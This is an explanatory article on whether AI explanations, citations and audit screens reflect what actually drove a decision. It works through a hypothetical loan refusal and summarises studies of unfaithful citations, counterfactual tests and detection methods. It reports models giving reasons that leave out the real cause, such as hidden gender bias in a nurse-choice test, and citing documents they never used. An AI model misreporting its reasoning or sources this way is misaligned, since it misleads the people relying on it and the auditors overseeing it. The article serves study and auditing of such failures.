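# Whether explanation and audit interfaces faithfully reflect the evidence an AI decision used

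## What do explanation and audit screens show, and what makes them faithful?

Software that assesses loans, screens job applicants or answers questions from documents usually displays other information with its result, such as a link to a source, a written reason, a set of scores, a log of the steps taken or warnings about anything irregular. Loan officers, recruiters and auditors read these displays as evidence of why the system reached its result, and some applicants, such as people refused credit in the United States, have a right to the reasons. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually influenced the output, so an explanation can look correct in every detail and still be unfaithful.

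### One loan file, one screen, several possible causes

Suppose an applicant named Dana Reyes asks a lender for $15,000. Her file holds four documents. The payslip shows take-home pay of $2,900 a month. Page 2 of the bank statement shows the same $2,900 arriving from her employer. The credit report lists two late card payments from three years ago. The lender's policy sets a minimum take-home income of $3,000 a month and requires staff to disregard late payments more than two years old. An AI system processes the file, and the loan officer's screen shows "denied", a link to page 2 of the bank statement and the reason "insufficient income". The log is complete and there are no warning flags.

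Everything on this screen checks out. Page 2 does show $2,900, the figure is below the minimum, and the policy does call for a refusal. Yet quite different processes could have produced it:

- The model compared the deposit on page 2 with the minimum in the policy, as the screen suggests.
- The model reacted to the late payments, against the policy, and would have refused Reyes at any income. It then wrote "insufficient income" because that is a common reason for refusals, and linked to a page that agreed.
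- The model took her pay from the payslip and compared it with a minimum it had picked up in training, which happened to be $3,000 as well. Income did decide the matter, but neither the linked page nor the lender's policy played any part.

The difference matters if Reyes gets a raise to $3,400 and applies again. She will get the loan if income caused the first refusal, but she will be refused again if the late payments did.

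### What ordinary code records and what the model writes

The lender's system uses a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text that writes one small piece at a time, each depending on everything before it. The model's memory, which papers call parametric knowledge, is what it learned in training and can state without any document. The system also uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which search software fetches passages from the file and places them in the model's input for it to answer from. The model can still draw on its memory when it answers, which is why a remembered minimum could enter Reyes's case.

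The model and ordinary code produce source links together. According to *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, code splits each document into sentences, the model writes its answer with citations in a standard format, and code turns those citations into quoted text and a location such as a page number. Anthropic has described the links as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. For Reyes, that would guarantee that page 2 exists and holds the quoted words, but the model still chose which page to cite. Other systems search for supporting passages only after the model has finished answering. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such links unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model produced the answer.

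The model generates the reason for its decision by the same process as the rest of its text. Some systems prompt the model for a reason after the decision. Others have it write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. Neither procedure compares the reason with the computation behind the decision.

Feature scores, which Reyes's screen does not have, divide a result among the inputs. A lender might see a refusal attributed mostly to income and a little to late payments. A separate program calculates the scores. SHAP, the method later sections examine, hides parts of the input at random and measures the effect on the output (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*).

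Ordinary code also writes the audit log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for monitoring software, lists what to store for each call to a model: the model's name, its settings, the amount of text in and out and, if the operator opts in, the full input and output. None of these fields records how any part of the input influenced the result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a fuller record, time-ordered and tamper-evident, that also shows who approved a model version and who waived a rule.

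Exception flags often come from fixed rules. Fannie Mae, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, has an automated assessment system that raises a flag when, for example, someone refinancing their main home gives a current address that differs from the property's. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Potential Red Flag Messages* (2026), the flags do not affect the system's recommendation, and the absence of a flag does not mean the company accepts the data as accurate. A rule like this would not flag Reyes's file, however the model used it, because no document is missing and no figures conflict.

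The parts of the screen that ordinary code produces reliably show only what text went in, what text came out, and that page 2 exists. If the log contains the words "insufficient income", the model did write them. But the model also produced the two items that bear on why Reyes was refused, the reason and the choice of page.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and support

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Reyes's screen looks the same whatever caused the refusal, so it is equally plausible in every case. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a highly plausible explanation with low faithfulness might be the worst case, and gave the example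 of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasons.

Their distinction rules out some tempting ways of checking explanations. One is to ask people whether an explanation looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness this way, since "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Another is to test whether users make better decisions with the explanation than without it. As a counterexample, they imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model worked. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a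 follow-up by the same two researchers, goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

Language models make the problem worse because they write well. In *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for these models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) find that a response's tone and style do not reliably indicate whether it has any grounding. A confident, well-phrased reason for refusing Reyes is therefore not evidence that the model used that reason.

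Support is a different property again. A cited passage supports a claim if the claim follows from the passage, and anyone holding the document can check that. Page 2 supports the statement that Reyes takes home $2,900, whether or not the model used page 2. For a citation to be faithful, Wallat and colleagues require that the cited document be among those the system retrieved, that it support the statement, and that it have had a causal effect on the statement. Most evaluations stop at support. (Some papers confusingly call support "answer faithfulness".)

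The causal condition concerns provenance, meaning whether a claim came from the supplied documents or from the model's memory. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a citation marker as "a promise about provenance". A post-rationalised citation breaks that promise because the model drew the answer from elsewhere and then attached a source that supports the claim. Nothing visible in the citation shows that this happened.

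*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways a written explanation can fail. An explanation is incomplete if it omits any information in the input that had a causal effect on the answer, and unsound if it credits any information that had no such effect.

If the late payments alone caused Reyes's refusal, "insufficient income" is both unsound and incomplete. An explanation can also have only one of these faults. If the model would have approved her despite the $100 shortfall had her credit record been clean, and despite the late payments had she earned enough, "insufficient income" is sound but incomplete. If the screen gave "insufficient income and late payments" when only the late payments counted, the explanation would be complete but unsound. Incompleteness is probably harder for a loan officer to notice, since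 everything on the screen can be true.

A two-word reason can't list every factor that slightly affected a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation loses information because it approximates the process it describes. They say researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. For Reyes, an explanation that leaves out a factor that would have reversed the decision is clearly not faithful enough.

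None of these terms establishes whether the decision was good. Suppose Reyes took home $3,900 and the model misread the figure as $2,900. "Insufficient income" would be a faithful explanation of a bad decision, and a useful one, because the loan officer would know where to look for the mistake. In the late-payments case, the refusal was correct under the policy, but the model reached it in a way the policy forbids, and the explanation doesn't show this. An explanation has to account for a model's errors as well as its successes, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers to measure faithfulness.

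### Testing influence from the outside

A loan officer cannot see how the model reaches a decision, but someone with access to the system can test its explanation. In a counterfactual test, they change one part of the input, keep the rest fixed and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Atanasova and colleagues used an early version for written explanations in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They inserted words into the input and counted an explanation as unfaithful if the insertion changed the model's answer but the new explanation did not mention the inserted words. They warned that the resulting rate is not an overall estimate of unfaithfulness, because the test cannot catch every case.

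Luo and colleagues illustrate such a test with an example from Matton and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Each candidate came with a short list of strengths. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the genders but kept the ages and strengths the same. The model now chose the 54-year-old, described as a woman, 70% of the time, up from 26%. Its explanations mentioned traits and skills in more than 80% of cases and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

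A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected 30 responses for each version of a prompt. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would return. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had caused the error. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", which left the arithmetic unchanged, the error fell to 1 in 30. They counted an edit as having an effect only if it shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points.

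The same method can be used on Reyes's file. Each row of the table lists one possible cause of the refusal and the result to expect after each edit if that cause is the real one.

| What moved the decision | Raise pay to $3,900 in both documents | Delete the late payments | Lower the policy minimum to $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 2, compared with the policy | approved | denied | approved |
| The late payments | denied | approved | denied |
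| The payslip, compared with a remembered minimum | approved | denied | denied |
| Low income or late payments, either one being enough | denied | denied | denied |

In the bottom row, either of two factors is enough for a refusal, so changing one at a time has no effect, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. Only changing both at once would reveal their effect. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) raises this problem for credit refusals.

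The reason given in that row is also ambiguous. "Insufficient income" could mean that the refusal depended on income, so that a higher salary would have brought approval, or that the low income was enough for a refusal whatever else the file contained. In the bottom row the first claim is false and the second is true. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model, and that the choice of which claim to test must depend partly on the explanation's purpose. An applicant who wants to know what to fix before applying again needs to know what the refusal depended on.

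Edits can also change more than the tester intended. Raising only the deposit on page 2 to test the link creates a conflict with the payslip, and the model might react to that conflict. Karvonen and colleagues screened out experiments with such confounds when they built their evaluation set.

The same logic can be used to test how informative an explanation is. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne and colleagues give a model's explanation to a second model and ask it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. A faithful explanation should improve the prediction. Anyone told "insufficient income" would predict approval for Reyes at $3,900, and would be wrong if the late payments were the reason for the denial.

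### What needs a look inside the model

Parcalabescu and Frank object that none of this measures faithfulness. They argue that tests that edit the input measure self-consistency, because they compare outputs with other outputs. A model might produce its answers and explanations by separate internal routes and still appear consistent, so consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They ran existing tests on the same 11 models and 5 tasks and got differing results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, notes that researchers still rely on proxies because they cannot observe the decision process directly, and that conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

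How much the objection matters depends on the question. Karvonen and colleagues accept the restriction and define an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour, which experiments can check, rather than its internal computation. Reyes, and a lender that owes her an accurate reason, mostly need to know about behaviour, such as whether a higher income or a cleaner credit record would have changed the result. Edits to her application can answer that, even if the lender only rents the model.

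Provenance is harder to establish, because a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) therefore argue for examining the model's internal computation. Their method, activation patching, runs the model once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copies selected internal values from one run into the other, and measures whether the model becomes more or less likely to add a citation. In the small open model they studied, they found signs that the decision to cite can run in parallel with writing the answer. The method needs full access to the model's internals, which a lender using a commercial model over the internet will not normally have. Such a lender can establish that Reyes's refusal did not depend on page 2, but if the payslip held the same figure, it cannot establish whether the model used page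 2 at all.

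## Did the model use the documents it links to?

A model can answer from memory and still cite a passage that agrees, because the documents a system fetches often repeat facts the model learned in training. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and the system fetches a passage stating that it is Berlin. The answer and the citation are the same whether the model took the fact from the passage or already had it, and a reader who follows the link finds the claim confirmed.

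Researchers have tested whether models use the documents they cite by planting words in irrelevant passages, copying values from one run of a model into another, and altering facts in the documents. The results leave little doubt that models sometimes cite documents they did not use. How often this happens is much less clear, partly because the tests measure different things.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

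Wallat and colleagues introduced the distinction between a cited document that only supports a claim and one that also influenced it, in a paper posted in December 2024. The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), includes an experiment on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from 2024 that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations.

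The researchers suspected that the model might choose citations by matching words. They first had it answer questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase from an answer for which the model had cited a source, added it to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. After the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to an excerpt about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that excerpt as a source for the casting.

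When the phrase went into a random passage, Command R+ cited that passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% (273 of 476) for passages that the model had judged relevant but left uncited, and 55% (290 of 525) for passages it had cited for something else. The paper's summary gives the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which is easy to misread because the 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited in the condition with the highest rate. Nobody measured the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

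Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted passages could have supplied the answers. Given only the planted passage, the model reproduced the phrase 14% to 21% of the time, compared with 30% or more when given passages it had originally cited. They had expected a figure near zero for the planted passages, so a few of the citations they counted as unfaithful may have been faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

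Khan and Bhuyan found lower rates than Wallat and colleagues. On the question collection that Wallat and colleagues had used, the model switched its citation to the document with the planted words in 14.0% of cases. On three other collections, the figures were 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9%. Different citation rules probably explain part of the gap. In the earlier study, Command R+ cited about three documents for a typical statement, so it could add the planted one without dropping another. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so their model could cite the wrong source only by dropping the right one.

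Khan and Bhuyan also asked how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. For passages that were retrieved but not cited, the rate is 0%, because removing the words restores the original input exactly. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the rate is 100% for passages the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer, so the 79% to 90% measured with the planted words showed nothing. Wallat and colleagues counted citations of the planted phrase itself, so this problem does not invalidate their 55% figure, but it shows how easily such a test can inflate a rate.

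Training a model to answer correctly did not help either. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, in a test that could detect a change of about 7 percentage points, and one was 3 points worse on one collection. The rewards did not depend on whether a citation pointed to the passage the sentence was based on.

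The test shows that citations can follow surface wording, but it cannot show that the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing the television summary could count as obedience, because their instructions told the model to answer only from the passages and, after the planting, the summary really did contain the claim's words. Whether or not it was obeying, the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage.

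### Inside one small model

Van Dort and Heuss applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to see what a citation depends on. They copied activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each word at each layer, between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one.

For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the irrelevant one was a sentence of the same form about something else. The model had instructions to cite the document only if it used it. After writing the answer, the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Its preference, L, is the score it gives the bracket minus the score it gives the full stop. The effect of copying activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is then:

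effect = (L after copying − L with the irrelevant document) ÷ (L with the relevant document − L with the irrelevant document)

In a hypothetical example, if L is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after copying, the effect is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5, which means the copied activations restored half of the model's tendency to cite.

Changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that early layers detect that the question and the document name the same thing, and that later layers pass this signal on. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, although later layers did gather signals there. These activations would probably have mattered more if the model had cited the document because it took "Kampala"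 from it.

In a second experiment, the researchers amplified the citation-promoting components by 20%. The model then supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, with almost no change in whether its answers were right. This strengthens the evidence that the mechanism for citing is at least partly separate from the one that produces the answers.

Testing one small model can establish that such a mechanism exists, but not how common unfaithful citations are or whether a larger model, or one trained specifically to cite, works the same way. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model arrived at its answers, so they did not measure how much answering and citing overlap. Their main experiments used simple one-fact questions with a single document. When they amplified the same components on 6,808 questions that needed several documents, the share of answers citing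 exactly the right set rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, which suggests that the mechanism carries over but explains only a little of what harder citation tasks require.

### Changing a date and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether an answer came from memory. They changed a fact in the documents, asked the same question again and read which version came back. One of their cases works like this:

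1. The model answers "When was the first Apple iPhone made?" from five retrieved passages. Its answer and the passages both give 2007.
2. The tester checks that 2007 does not appear in the question, where the model could read it whatever the passages contained.
3. The tester replaces 2007 with 1967 throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the question again.

Qwen2.5-7B replied that the iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, so the year came from the passages. Its citations are faithful even though the answer is wrong. In another case, the researchers changed the year in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. The same model still gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of the passages, so the researchers count that answer as coming from memory. If an answer contains both values or neither, the test is usually inconclusive and the researchers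 discard the case.

They ran 800 questions through each of six open models. The percentages below are shares of the cases that gave a verdict.

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory-based answers that carried a citation | Objections to the altered source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 12 of 27 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 36 of 38 | 0 |
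| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 35 of 35 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 50 of 56 | 140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 66 of 70 | 5 |

Except for the two smallest models, which often ignored the citation format, the models added citations to 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory. They added citations about as often to answers taken from the passages, so a reader can learn almost nothing about where an answer came from by seeing that it has a citation.

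The rate rose with size within the Qwen family, although the evidence comes mostly from the smallest and largest models. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

These percentages are not fixed properties of the models. Abbas and colleagues varied the distance between the true and false dates for two of them:

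| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that refuses to date the iPhone to the 1800s is showing good judgement, but the test counts this as answering from memory. The researchers acknowledge that the test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they consider the smallest change the closest approximation to provenance. If so, 4.6% and 8.5% are better estimates than the headline range of 1.2% to 15.7%, but they are available for only two models.

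Whether a model follows an altered detail also depends on the rest of the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments on documents that contradict a model's memory. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. In the other, researchers gave models fluent new passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. When only one detail is swapped, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer, which is evidence against the change. Changing only a date has the same weakness, because a passage about a touchscreen phone is implausible as a document from 1967.

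Small details of the procedure also affected the results. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues altered the text of the passages but not the titles, so a page headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the true year. Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four. Fetching more or fewer passages had no clear effect.

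The last column of the first table records warnings that the researchers had not planned for. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false year from the passages, 2029, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Its answers included a warning like this in about a quarter of all cases, including 43 where the date had moved by only two to five years. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as drawn from the passages because they give the altered value. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

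Human judges were more likely than the automatic test to attribute such answers to memory. Three people labelled 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority verdict matched those labels 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the test had attributed the answer to the passages and the people had attributed it to memory, usually because the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. Objecting is arguably better than silently following either one, because the reader learns that the document conflicts with the model's memory.

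### How detection methods work

Testing citations by altering documents requires generating a second answer for every claim. A system that serves customers would need a way to flag suspect citations that takes less computation. Abbas and colleagues compared several candidates on the same claims, using the results of the date test as the correct labels.

Each method was scored by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen memory-based claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen document-based one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a method scores two memory-based claims 0.9 and 0.4, and three document-based claims 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The memory-based claim has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

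In the formulas below, q is the question, D is the full set of documents, d is one of those documents, and c is the claim. The model assigns probability p(c | q, D) to the claim's wording, given the question and the documents.

**Entailment checks.** A separate, smaller model reads a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim follows from the passage. The check takes the best result over all the passages:

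support = the highest value, over every d in D, of P(d entails c)

Low support makes a claim suspect. This is the standard way to verify citations automatically.

**Leave-one-out removal.** The tester deletes one document and measures how much less likely the claim becomes:

influence of d = log p(c | q, D) − log p(c | q, D without d)

If no deletion makes much difference, the documents seem to have contributed little and the claim is suspect.

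**ContextCite.** This method deletes many random combinations of documents, 64 per claim in this experiment, and records the model's response to each. It then fits a simple formula, called a surrogate, that approximates the responses:

predicted response = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Each m is 1 if its document is present and 0 if not. The fitted weight w is that document's estimated influence. The fit is sparse, meaning it favours solutions in which most weights are zero.

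**Comparing the model with and without documents.** Here the tester removes all the documents at once and looks only at the point in the answer where the disputed value v, such as a year, appears:

change = log p(v | q, D) − log p(v | q)

In an invented example, the model gives a year a probability of 0.95 with the documents. If the probability without them is 0.90, the documents raise its natural log by only 0.05, and the model could evidently produce the year without them. If the probability without them is 0.02, the log rises by 3.9, and the model's answer depends on the documents. Abbas and colleagues adopted a version that instead compares entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

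The table gives each method's average over the six models and its lowest and highest results. It includes some variants that use the same questions at a different level of detail.

| Method | What it measures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy change at the value | Spread of probabilities with and without documents | 0.79 (0.70–0.88) |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence at the value | Distance between the two sets of probabilities | 0.79 (0.67–0.90) |
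| ConSens | With-and-without comparison over a longer stretch of text | 0.70 (0.62–0.75) |
| Sufficiency | Whether the passage is enough for the claim | 0.67 (0.60–0.81) |
| Sentence likelihood | With-and-without comparison over the sentence | 0.67 (0.60–0.73) |
| Leave-one-out, summed | Total of the drops from single deletions | 0.62 (0.55–0.68) |
| Leave-one-out, largest | Biggest drop from a single deletion | 0.61 (0.54–0.67) |
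| Necessity | Whether the claim needs the passage | 0.59 (0.52–0.69) |
| Entailment check | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 (0.45–0.55) |
| ContextCite | Fitted influence of each source | 0.51 (Qwen2.5-7B only) |
| TrustMargin | Margin between memory and retrieved evidence | 0.46 (0.38–0.53) |

Most of these methods were built for other purposes, such as finding which passage contributes most to a claim, so a low score here does not mean they serve those purposes poorly. Abbas and colleagues also tested the published version only of ContextCite, and used their own reimplementations of the other methods.

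Entailment checks were no better than guessing at detecting whether the model had used the documents it linked to, and three further entailment models gave much the same result. In ordinary use, this is because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written, so the passage supports the claim and the check correctly passes.

That cannot explain the result in this experiment, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. None of the 35 memory-based claims from Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage containing the value it stated. Yet the checker gave these claims more support on average than the document-based ones, 0.33 against 0.21, because it missed a contradiction over a single number. A better checker might catch such contradictions in altered documents, but it would not help with unaltered ones, where there is no contradiction to find.

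Removing a document is also a poor test of whether the model used it. If four other passages give the same date, or the model learned it in training, deleting one passage barely changes the probability of the claim, even if the model took the date from that passage.

The with-and-without comparison does better because it detects whether the model could have produced the value without the documents. Measuring at the value itself helps, since only one of the perhaps dozen word fragments in a sentence is in dispute. However, the researchers had chosen the value themselves, so they knew where to measure. When they had to score every number in the answer and take the most suspicious, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Probabilities measured only with the documents present were useless on nearly every model, because the passage makes the value highly probable whether or not the model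 could have produced it unaided.

Even the best signal therefore detects whether the model already knew the answer rather than whether it used the documents. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any documents for 220 claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of them. The signal's AUROC on these 220 claims was only 0.65.

### Why most alarms would be false

Unfaithful citations are a small minority of all citations, which limits what a detector can do even with an AUROC near 0.8. In a hypothetical case, a system produces 1,000 cited claims, of which 80 are unfaithful. A detector catches 70% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flags 25% of the rest.

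| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Faithful | 230 | 690 | 920 |
| Total | 286 | 714 | 1,000 |

Only 56 of the 286 flags are right, a precision of about 20%. If the screen marked all 286 citations as "not from this document", it would mislabel 230 of them and still miss 24 unfaithful citations.

Abbas and colleagues work out when flagging is worth it. Let r be the cost of missing an unfaithful citation divided by the cost of a false flag. Flagging pays only if:

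precision > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

If a miss and a false flag are equally harmful, r is 1 and precision has to exceed 50% for flagging to help. At the 20% precision in this example, a miss would have to be more than about four times as harmful as a false flag. Precision never rose above 45% on the six models tested, so flagging always did more harm than good when the two errors were weighted equally. It began to help when misses were given more weight. The best result was a 46% reduction in harm for Qwen2.5-14B, with misses weighted five times as heavily as false flags and the detector flagging 35% of the claims.

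A flag can still help reviewers choose which claims to check. In the illustrative case, a reviewer who examines the 286 flagged claims finds 56 unfaithful citations, whereas 286 claims chosen at random would contain about 23. But a system that presents the flag as a verdict misleads its users, because the other 230 flagged claims have faithful citations.

### Separating the answer, the citation and the influence

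In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) propose reporting answer correctness, citation match and document influence separately, because a combined score would hide disagreements between them. They tested their system on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each question needs facts from more than one document. HotpotQA lists the right answer to each question and the documents that support it.

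Citation match compares the titles the model cites with those on that list. Precision, P, is the share of cited titles that are on the list, and recall, R, is the share of listed titles that the model cites. The two combine into one score, F = 2PR ÷ (P + R). If the list has two titles and the model cites one of them plus one unlisted title, then P, R and F are all 0.5.

For influence, the ideal measure would compare the model's probabilities over possible outputs with and without a document, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

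influence of d = KL( p(output | q, D) ‖ p(output | q, D without d) )

Their software did not expose those probabilities, so the researchers deleted each document, generated a new answer and measured the visible changes:

influence score = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

Both changes range from 0 to 1. Each document then gets one of four labels: cited and influential, cited with little influence, influential but uncited, or neither. Removing a document can shift the probabilities without changing the model's top choice of words, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the document had no effect.

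The system answered 53.5% of the questions correctly and had an average citation match of 71.6%, so it often cited the right documents and still gave an answer that the scorer marked wrong. This is good evidence for keeping the first two measurements separate. There is much less evidence on whether the documents influenced the answers. Testing this by deleting documents one at a time requires generating about eleven answers per question, and Faizan and Alharthi switched this step off for the full run.

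The only remaining evidence is one worked example, in which the model had to say whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents. But according to the labels, only one of those documents had influenced the answer, along with seven it hadn't cited.

Those labels may be unreliable. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, so at least half the documents usually qualify by design. In the example, the ten documents' scores averaged 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest was at least about 0.65, and removing any one document changed the output heavily. The scores may reflect the model's tendency to reword its answer whenever the input changes. ProvenAI's proposal to separate citation from influence is sensible, but its evidence of a gap between them comes from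 a single case and a measure that barely distinguishes the documents.

### What it means to use a document

Part of the difficulty is that "used" is ambiguous. Suppose five passages all give the date of the first iPhone and the model also remembers it. Deleting any one passage would not change the answer, and deleting all five might not either. One could argue that the model used none of the passages, since it needed none, or that it used all of them, since each would have been enough. Reyes's file raised the same problem, because low income and late payments were each enough for a refusal. Requiring a causal effect, as Wallat and colleagues do, does not settle which interpretation of "used" is right.

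Altering a value in the documents makes them differ from the model's memory, so the answer shows which source the model follows when the two conflict. In ordinary use, they usually don't conflict. Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passage in 191 of the 220 cases where it already knew the value, but that does not prove it had relied on the original passage. Nor does a memory-based answer to altered documents prove that the original answer came from memory. The model might have taken the date from the passage at first and turned to memory only when the new date looked wrong. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that a model that cited a document faithfully may switch to other evidence or to its memory if the relevant information in that document changes.

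For many purposes, it is enough to know how the model handles a conflict between a document and its memory. If Reyes's lender lowers its income minimum from $3,000 to $2,500, it needs the model to apply the new figure rather than a remembered one. Altering the policy document tests whether the model does this, even if nobody can establish where the $3,000 in her original refusal came from.

Abbas and colleagues go further and argue that a passage does not confirm a claim unless the model used it to produce that claim, which seems too strong. A payslip showing $2,900 is good evidence that Reyes takes home $2,900, whatever the model did with it. But if the citation is unfaithful, readers can't be sure that the answer would change if the document did. Readers who can't judge the passage themselves also have less reason to trust the answer because of the quality of its source.

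### Current models and deep-research products

The date test used small, older models. Studies from 2026 tested much stronger commercial products, but the large studies below measured whether the linked documents support the answer rather than whether the model used them.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to models from the same four companies, including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They split the answers into individual claims and had language models check each claim against the web pages the search had returned.

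The citation next to a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, and other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15% to 20% were not supported by any of the pages. These claims also received the lowest ratings for factual accuracy, 2.84 out of 5 for ChatGPT, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation.

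Amani and colleagues are concerned that the products use pages without crediting them. They may be right, but a claim that matches an uncited page could equally have come from the model's memory. Checking whether the page supports the claim cannot show which source the model used, and for the same reason it cannot expose a post-rationalised citation.

Deep-research products search many sources and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compares 14 models on this task. For the strongest commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed a factual accuracy check. A citation can't be faithful if it doesn't support its claim, so a large share of these citations fail whether or not the model used the page.

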